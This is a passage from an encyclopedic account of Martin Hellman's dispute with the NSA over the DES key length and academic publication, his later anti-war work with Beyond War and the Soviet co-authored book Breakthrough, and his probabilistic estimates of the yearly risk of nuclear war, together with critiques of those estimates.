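Hellman then had to decide whether to go public. He reasoned that America had the most to lose from weak encryption, because it relied on computers more than any other major power and much more than the Soviet Union. He also saw little reason to trust the government with everyone's private data so soon after Watergate. By his own account, which only he can confirm, another thought occurred to him as he was deciding: "Forget about what's right and wrong. You have a tiger by the tail." He believed at the time that he had dismissed this thought and decided on the merits.

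The campaign brought press coverage and probably contributed to the 1976 workshops, but NBS issued DES in 1977 with its 56-bit key unchanged.

### The NSA's case

The NSA had reason to worry about a strong published standard. It collected huge amounts of foreign traffic by computer and picked out the small part that mattered, which was possible because almost nobody outside governments enciphered anything. A standard with official US approval would be available to foreign governments and companies as well as to American banks. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) quotes Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in 1977, on the compromise it wanted: a cipher that would protect people and companies against competitors, but not against "a country with a dedicated effort" to break it.

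On those terms, 56 bits was a defensible choice in 1977. Diffie and Hellman conceded two years later that only a large intelligence organisation could then build their machine in secret. But they objected that a standard stays in use for many years while computers get cheaper, and that the people relying on it deserved to know which attackers it would not stop.

The agency's public statements are harder to defend. In a 1979 speech, Inman said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. But according to an internal NSA history, later declassified, the agency had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. IBM resisted, and the two settled on 56. Hellman was therefore right to suspect that the short key was deliberate.

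### The arms-export letter

The dispute soon widened from the length of one key to whether academics could publish on cryptography at all. According to the NSA's history, the agency regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material. In July 1977 Joseph A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute and the authors might be breaking federal law, including the rules on exporting weapons. Meyer didn't name Hellman but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Reporters at *Science* found that Meyer worked for the NSA.

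The letter was not an official threat of prosecution. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the employee as acting "unofficially." But Hellman and his students could not be sure of that, and they were due to present their work at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University in October. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo, Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed cryptography and that weak commercial ciphers also threatened national security. He added that he had tried to avoid topics that would concern the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones to avoid.

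Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal. The laws on classified information did not seem to cover research done without access to secrets. A prosecutor could perhaps treat a public talk as an arms export, but a court might reject that reading under the First Amendment. Hellman remembers him adding that Stanford would defend them in court, but if they lost, "we can't go to jail for you."

Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, since a long court case would hurt them more than it would a tenured professor, and Stanford might struggle to justify paying their legal costs. Merkle and Pohlig first wanted to give their papers anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and nobody prosecuted him for it.

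### Inman's visit and change of view

Meyer had written his letter on Inman's first day as director, and the uproar made Inman curious. As far as he knew, only governments and drug dealers bought encryption, so he went to California to find out why young academics cared about it. In 1978 his office telephoned Hellman to propose a meeting. Hellman says the other senior people at the agency had opposed it. By Hellman's account, Inman opened by saying it was nice to see that Hellman didn't have horns. Hellman, who had been thinking of himself as Luke Skywalker and the NSA as Darth Vader, said the same to him.

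Inman learned that the researchers expected a large private need for cryptography that the government would not meet, but he still wanted some control over what they published. He first sought a law, which the NSA's history describes as "dead on arrival" in Congress. Hellman told him it wouldn't have worked anyway, because resentful academics would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. Inman then arranged for researchers to voluntarily send papers to the agency for review, a system that lasted about ten years. The NSA also kept its influence over standards and some research grants, which attracted less attention than a fight over free speech.

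Inman, who died in November 2026, later came to agree with much of Hellman's position. Foreign users had taken up encryption more slowly than he had feared, so the agency lost less intelligence than it had expected. Thieves had also stolen parts of the design of the F-35 fighter from inadequately protected computers. He told *Stanford Magazine* that if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly strong systems could become available to protect companies as well as the government.

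Hellman cites this as proof that going public was the right decision. It supports him on the value of commercial encryption, but it is weaker evidence about DES in particular. Because the campaign failed to lengthen the key, nobody found out how much intelligence the NSA would have lost to a stronger standard in the 1970s.

From 1994 to 1996, Hellman served on the National Research Council committee that wrote *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Before starting, he imagined that he alone could decide whether to lift all export controls on encryption, and found himself much more worried about terrorists and criminals than before. He concluded that he had been free to argue against the controls because the NSA and the FBI had done the worrying for him. He still favoured looser controls, and the committee recommended relaxing them gradually without abolishing them.

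Hellman does not think researchers should publish everything they find. In 2014 he said that simply publishing a fast way to break RSA would be unethical, because it would expose everybody's information before they could switch to something else. He didn't know what the discoverer should do instead, since too many people would need a private warning. His warning about DES was an easier case because the key length was already public and the remedy was to choose a longer key.

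### The 1981 reassessment

When an interviewer for the K1 Project's *Navigating and Spreading Awareness About Nuclear Risk* (2016) asked how he became interested in nuclear weapons, Hellman answered, "That's easy: my wife." By around 1980 their marriage was close to collapse. Dorothie Hellman took him to meetings of a group founded by retired Stanford professor Harry Rathbun and his wife, Emilia. He says she more or less dragged him along for the first six months, but then he began to see the point and became deeply involved. The group later became Beyond War, a movement against nuclear war.

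Hellman says he had been using logic to win arguments at home. He once told his wife that she couldn't feel a certain way because it didn't make sense. As he learned to look for what was right in her position, he recognised that he had argued the same way in his fight with the NSA. He had magnified every argument on his side and tried to discredit every argument on the other, including the valid ones.

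In the summer of 1981, at a week-long seminar run by the group, he watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. They told the interviewer they had joined the project to get the bomb before the Nazis did, but they had no good answer when he asked why they had carried on after Germany surrendered. The physicist Robert Wilson said he could not understand why he hadn't walked away, and that it was as though "we had been programmed" to finish the job.

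Hellman guessed that they also had motives they would not admit to themselves, such as the wish to be a war hero. He grants that he can't be sure about them, but he was sure that in 1976 he had wanted the fame of taking on the NSA and had then found respectable reasons for doing so. By 2014 he thought nothing the agency said could have stopped him, because he was "too ego-involved." He still thinks he made the right choice, but calls that luck. In their place, the same way of deciding could have led him to keep working on the bomb, and he vowed not to fool himself again. When the patent fight with RSA Data Security later made him angry, he left a key business decision to Stanford's licensing director, who had the same financial interest but no grudge.

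This account rests on Hellman's own testimony, given decades later, after he had adopted the group's way of thinking about conflict. The 1977 memo to Schwartz shows that he had serious arguments at the time and could state the other side's case fairly, at least to his own lawyer, but not whether the arguments or the ambition came first. He may be too hard on himself, since people can want to do something and also have good reasons for it. His more modest claim is that he never tested those reasons properly because he already knew what he wanted them to prove.

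### Beyond War and *Breakthrough*

Hellman says he made the shift to save his marriage, not the world, but Beyond War also gave him the argument that every war has some chance of getting out of control and turning nuclear, so if countries keep fighting wars, one eventually will. If each war had a 1% chance of turning nuclear, a purely illustrative figure, the chance of at least one nuclear war would reach 50% after about 69 wars. The group concluded that the only lasting solution was to stop fighting wars altogether, not just to reduce the number of weapons.

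The argument is sound as long as the chance of escalation per war doesn't keep shrinking towards zero. But it doesn't show that ending war is the most practical remedy, since making each war less likely to escalate would also give more time. Supporters of deterrence can add that fear of nuclear weapons has helped keep the great powers from fighting each other. Hellman has since softened the slogan and now speaks of avoiding "needless wars," though he thinks all the recent ones have been needless.

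The new work also changed how he thought about secrecy. He told Inman in about 1983 or 1984 that secrecy helps a country win a war but can be dangerous when the country is trying to avoid one. He cited the First World War, in which countries had misjudged one another's alliances and mobilisations. He suggested letting Soviet officials sit in on meetings of the US National Security Council in return for similar access in Moscow. Inman thought this was impractical, and Hellman now agrees that it was at the time.

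He was the principal editor of the movement's booklet, *Beyond War: A New Way of Thinking*, which six other members wrote. The title echoes Einstein's remark that the atom had changed everything except "our modes of thinking." In 1987, more than 30 Soviet and Western scholars produced a more ambitious work, *Breakthrough: Emerging New Thinking*. Its chief editors were Hellman and Anatoly Gromyko, a Soviet scholar whose father, Andrei, had been foreign minister for 28 years. Walker and Company published it in English, and the Moscow publisher Progress published it in Russian.

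The contributors asked how the two countries could escape the forces pushing them towards a clash, and what vision of the future they might share. Some wrote about how a nuclear war might start by accident, through computer faults or human error under stress, and others about how each side pictured its enemy. They called for a change in thinking on both sides that would lead to a world without war. This went well beyond arms control, which limits weapons but leaves the rivalry in place.

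It is hard to show that the book affected policy. Mikhail Gorbachev began promoting his own "new thinking" soon after he took power in 1985, and in December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Hellman recalls that until that month most Americans thought Gorbachev was faking. A book by scholars from both countries may have helped some readers take the change seriously, but the leaders were already moving in that direction. Its publication in Moscow may be better evidence of how much Soviet politics had already changed.

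## Estimating and reducing the yearly risk of nuclear war

Public support for work like *Breakthrough* faded when the Cold War ended. Hellman worked on easing ethnic tension on the Stanford campus until he retired, and a few years later he returned to nuclear weapons with a more technical question about the risk of existing policy. Critics kept rejecting changes to that policy as too risky, but nobody seemed to know the risk of keeping it unchanged. These critics "are implicitly assuming that the current approach is risk free," Hellman says in Blackman's *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009).

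Hellman expresses the risk as the chance of a nuclear war in a given year. Even 0.1% a year comes to almost 10% over a century.

### Learning from accidents that stopped short

Hellman defines a failure of nuclear deterrence as a nuclear war. Deterrence has not yet failed in this sense, so there are no failures to count. Engineers who design reactors and spacecraft have a similar problem. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare disaster from the chances of the steps that lead to it. An accident chain is a sequence of partial failures that ends in disaster if every step occurs.

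Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a book chapter from 2021, explains the method with the supersonic airliner Concorde. Until July 2000 no passenger had died in a Concorde crash, which made it look like the safest airliner in the world. Then one crashed in four steps:

1. A tyre hit debris on the runway and burst.
2. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
4. The fire brought the plane down.

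The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures punctured a fuel tank. For the last two steps, analysts could have looked at fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft and adjusted for the differences. Hellman thinks such a study might well have grounded the plane before anyone died.

That is easier to see afterwards. Concorde also had cracked wings, rudders that lost pieces in flight, and 152 known engine problems, 55 of which counted as significant risks. A study in 1999 would have had to pick out the tyres from all of these. But it could at least have counted tyre failures, because a tyre either bursts or doesn't. Hellman acknowledges that political crises come in degrees and depend heavily on human behaviour, which makes the method harder to apply to nuclear war.

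His main example is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but he thinks an estimate should account for 1962, when the coin teetered on its edge.

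### The 2008 estimate

Hellman published his first estimate in March 2008, in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. Since he was working alone, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for a Stanford course, goes through the four steps:

| Step | Chance of this step | Risk per year so far |
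| --- | --- | --- |
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

Hellman based the first two figures on history. He counted three possible triggers in about 50 years, or 6% a year. The triggers were the United States beginning to place missiles in Turkey in 1961, President Reagan threatening to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and the United States planning a missile defence system in eastern Europe in the 2000s. Only the first led to a major crisis, so he estimated a one-in-three chance that a trigger would do so. He considered a lower figure because leaders may have learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but concluded from the two later triggers that they had not learned enough.

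For the third step, he relied on people who had been in the room. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. These opinions support a range of 1% to 50%. Hellman raised the bottom to 10% because Bundy and Dillon had not known some important facts. (His 2021 chapter gives the 2008 range as 1% to 50%, but only 10% to 50% produces the published result.)

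One of those facts was that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. American destroyers used small depth charges to force one submarine to the surface. According to a crew member, the captain ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. The Soviets also had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel the invasion that many of Kennedy's advisers wanted.

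These facts are good reasons to distrust Bundy's 1%, but they don't establish another figure. In the 2021 chapter, Hellman suggests about a 25% chance that the submarine would have fired, because one of the two officers involved wanted to, but two officers are too few for a reliable percentage. The evidence on the battlefield weapons is mixed. Moscow decided during the crisis to forbid its commander in Cuba to use them, but Soviet officers there shot down an American spy plane without the permission their orders required.

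The last step, from the use of one nuclear weapon to full-scale war, has never happened either. Kennedy may already have meant full-scale war when he gave his odds, in which case including this step counts the same uncertainty twice and makes the estimated risk too low. Hellman again used 10% to 50% to avoid seeming alarmist.

He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every war that doesn't begin over Cuba, such as one that starts with a false alarm, nuclear terrorism or a crisis over Taiwan. The result is a lower bound only if the four figures are about right. If Hellman has overestimated the chance of a Cuban crisis turning nuclear, the real total could be below his range even with the other causes added.

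Hellman compares this risk with that of nuclear power. Designers of modern reactors aim for each to fail catastrophically at most once in a million years, so a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year is like living beside 200 to 5,000 reactors. The comparison somewhat understates the danger from reactors, because it uses a design target and real plants have done worse. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011.

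### The simpler argument for 1% a year

By 2020 Hellman preferred an argument with fewer steps, which left less room for mistakes and unconscious bias. It estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten, by excluding figures that are clearly too high or too low. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he credits James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory with persuading him that this was the better starting point.

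A risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years would be 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or less than 1 in 500. Hellman thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1%, which stands for a range of about 0.3% to 3%. At 1% a year, the chance of living 85 years without a nuclear war is 0.99<sup>85</sup>, or 43%, so the chance of a war is 57%.

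| Risk per year | Chance of no war in 60 years | Chance of war in 85 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 16% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 8% |

The middle column shows how much the argument depends on ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1%. Sixty years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but it is more likely if the risk is 0.1% than if it is 1%. The evidence against 0.1% therefore has to come from crises and near misses.

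Hellman makes that case by projecting over 1,000 years. There has been one crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, and at that rate there would be about 15 in 1,000 years. If each had a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war, the chance of at least one such war would be 79%. With Bundy's figure of 1%, it would be 14%.

Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 ends in full-scale war at more than 10%. With one such crisis every 66 years, a 10% chance gives a risk of about 0.15% a year, only just above the figure he wants to exclude. For these crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, two in three would have to end in full-scale war. Otherwise, smaller crises and accidents must account for most of the risk. Hellman expects about one smaller crisis every decade, such as the 2008 war in Georgia. If major crises contribute 0.15%, about one smaller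 crisis in 12 would have to end in full-scale war to bring the total to 1%, but only about one in 67 to bring it to 0.3%. The bottom of his range is therefore much easier to defend than the middle, although 1% remains possible because his 10% is a minimum.

### Weak points and Hellman's replies

Even the figure of one major crisis in 66 years is very uncertain. With only one event in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from one crisis every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

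Hellman also appeals to intuition. Over ten years, he informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that a yearly risk of 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. In an earlier version of the poll, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks*, he asked how long deterrence could last before people destroyed themselves. Almost everyone thought 10 years was too short and 1,000 too long, which left 100. These responses show that other people find his estimate plausible, but they are poor evidence that it is right. Most people have no experience of judging such risks, and it is easy to pick the middle option when the choices are 10, 100 and 1,000.

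Another objection is that the risk isn't the same every year. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* argues that coin tosses are the wrong comparison because one result can change the odds of the next. A war was less likely in 1963, for example, because the 1962 crisis had frightened both sides. Hellman agrees that the risk has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. But nobody can predict when the next such month will come, so he uses an average for the future.

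That is reasonable for the next few decades if the average isn't falling. But if the risk is 1% this year and halves every ten years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about 14%. Hellman answers that dangerous events have kept occurring since the Cold War. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he thought it might start a war with Russia. In 2008 Russian officers threatened to send nuclear-capable bombers to Cuba.

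Near misses like these are hard to interpret, because in each one someone also stopped the chain of events. Hellman replies that even when a backup cooling pump works perfectly, the engineers still have a main pump that failed. He is right that this should worry them, but to estimate the risk they would also need to know how often the backup fails, and in a nuclear crisis the backup is often one person's judgement.

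Survivorship bias also makes the years of peace weaker evidence that the risk is low. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone able to count the years without one would find an unbroken record, however high the risk was. This weakens the case against 10% a year, so correcting for it would raise Hellman's estimate. He makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says 10% might need another look if people have simply been lucky so far. The effect is probably modest, though, because a full-scale war would likely leave many survivors. Hellman expects one to kill more than a billion people, which is far short of everyone.

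His best reply to all these objections is that the exact figure doesn't matter much. Even a risk of 0.1% a year would give a child born today an 8% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. In the course handout, he argues that if the true risk were a hundredth of his estimate, it would still be at least ten times the risk of living next to a nuclear power plant.

### Cerf, the National Academies and other estimates

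Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols and has been friends with Hellman for 50 years, agrees that the risk is unacceptable but sees no need to estimate it. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) sets out both positions. Cerf thinks that mathematical arguments confuse many people and that others will twist the figures to suit themselves. He prefers Hellman's comparison, in which a man wearing a vest full of explosives sits down next to you and says not to worry, because only the presidents in Washington and Moscow have the buttons. You would get away from him as fast as you could, even though the vest hasn't gone off yet.

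Cerf may well be right about what persuades people. But he also writes that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable, which doesn't help much in choosing a policy, because every policy leaves some risk. Even if all countries dismantled their nuclear weapons, they could build them again. Comparing policies requires at least a rough idea of which risks are larger.

Hellman asks those who accept neither approach what evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, and whether anyone can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose risk is unknown. The second question also applies to the alternatives that worry his opponents, since nobody knows their risk either.

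In its defence law for 2020, Congress ordered a study of how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Hellman submitted his 1% argument to the National Academies committee that carried it out. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists his kind of estimate among the available methods but gives no estimate of its own, because the study did not include a risk analysis. The committee found little direct evidence for calculating the probability of nuclear war. It called the policy relevance of an overall figure "unclear," given the uncertainties and leaders' different attitudes to risk. It also concluded that comparing how much different options would reduce the risk, for example, may be more useful than absolute figures.

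The second part of the study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), says that a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, every way the present could lead to the outcome in question. Hellman's Cuban calculation doesn't do this, but it doesn't need to if its only purpose is to show that one route is already too dangerous. The 1% argument doesn't describe any routes.

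Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the risk at about 0.38% a year, near the bottom of Hellman's range. At that rate, the risk over 85 years is about 28%.

Much older figures cast doubt on Hellman's claim that nobody had analysed the risk before 2008. In 1972 Jack Greene of the US Office of Civil Defense reported that analysts at the RAND Corporation had settled on 1% a year in the early 1960s. In 1970 estimates averaged 1% at the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 2% at Greene's office. These seem to have been pooled opinions, so Hellman may have been the first to publish a step-by-step calculation. The agreement among estimates is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because everyone is reasoning from much the same history.

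### Reducing the risk

Hellman also uses accident chains to find places to break them, which fits the National Academies' preference for comparisons. On 27 October 1962 an American spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters' only air-to-air missiles were nuclear, and nothing but the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing. The Soviet and American fighters never met. We can see that letting the spy flight go ahead that day was a mistake without knowing the yearly risk of nuclear war.

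Hellman identifies two other weak links: alliances, which can draw large countries into small countries' quarrels, and leaders who drink. During the 1973 Middle East war, President Nixon's national security adviser put off a call from the British prime minister because Nixon was "loaded." Hellman thinks someone too drunk to drive legally should not be able to start a nuclear war.

Former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina have proposed more specific changes. They would end the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, forbid using them first or launching them on a warning of attack, and retire land-based missiles. In his comments to the committee, Hellman says the present risk has to be estimated before such changes can be judged, because a change that would be dangerous if the risk were 0.0001% a year might be highly desirable if it were 1%. But a high estimate would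 show only that some change is worthwhile, not which changes would make war less likely.

Hellman made a broader proposal of his own in *Rethinking National Security*, a 2019 report for the Federation of American Scientists. He argued that national security is becoming inseparable from global security. If one country's defences frighten another into a dangerous response, both end up less safe. Russia, for example, threatened to send bombers to Cuba in response to the American missile defence plan.

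Hellman wants Americans to re-examine the assumptions behind their policy. One is that superior conventional forces would let the United States win a war against Russia or China. He objects that such a war could turn nuclear, and that Russia's conventional weakness has already led Vladimir Putin to make nuclear threats.

Another assumption is that the other side is always the aggressor. In 2008 many Americans saw the war in Georgia as a simple Russian invasion, and the Republican vice-presidential candidate said the country should be ready to fight Russia if the conflict flared up again. A European Union investigation later found that Georgia had fired first and Russia had responded disproportionately. Kennedy similarly overlooked what his own side had done. On the first day of the missile crisis, he said the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which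 would be "goddamn dangerous," and Bundy had to remind him that the United States had done so.

Defenders of deterrence can accept all these examples and still reject the conclusion. Former defence secretary James Schlesinger thought that the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity." In *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, Scouras raises the possibility that nuclear weapons have prevented large conventional wars. If so, giving them up could cost millions of lives even without a nuclear war, and Hellman's estimate leaves this benefit out. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits either view. Hellman had warned for years that the expansion of NATO, the American-led alliance, was making Russia feel threatened. But Russia attacked a country outside the alliance and has not invaded any of its members, as a believer in deterrence would expect.

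Hellman says that questioning assumptions carries no risk because it does not change American defences. This is true of private study, but if the questioning is public, an adversary might take doubts about a commitment as a sign that the United States would not honour it.

In his 2019 lecture, *The Technological Imperative for Ethical Evolution*, Hellman argues more broadly that ethics must keep pace with technology. He sees the problem as extending beyond nuclear weapons to AI, genetic engineering and cyber-technology. He answers those who think people can't change that much by pointing out that Americans once considered it impossible to end slavery or give women the vote. Those are good precedents, but both campaigns took generations. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and a change in thinking takes 50 years, there is about a 40% chance that the war comes first.
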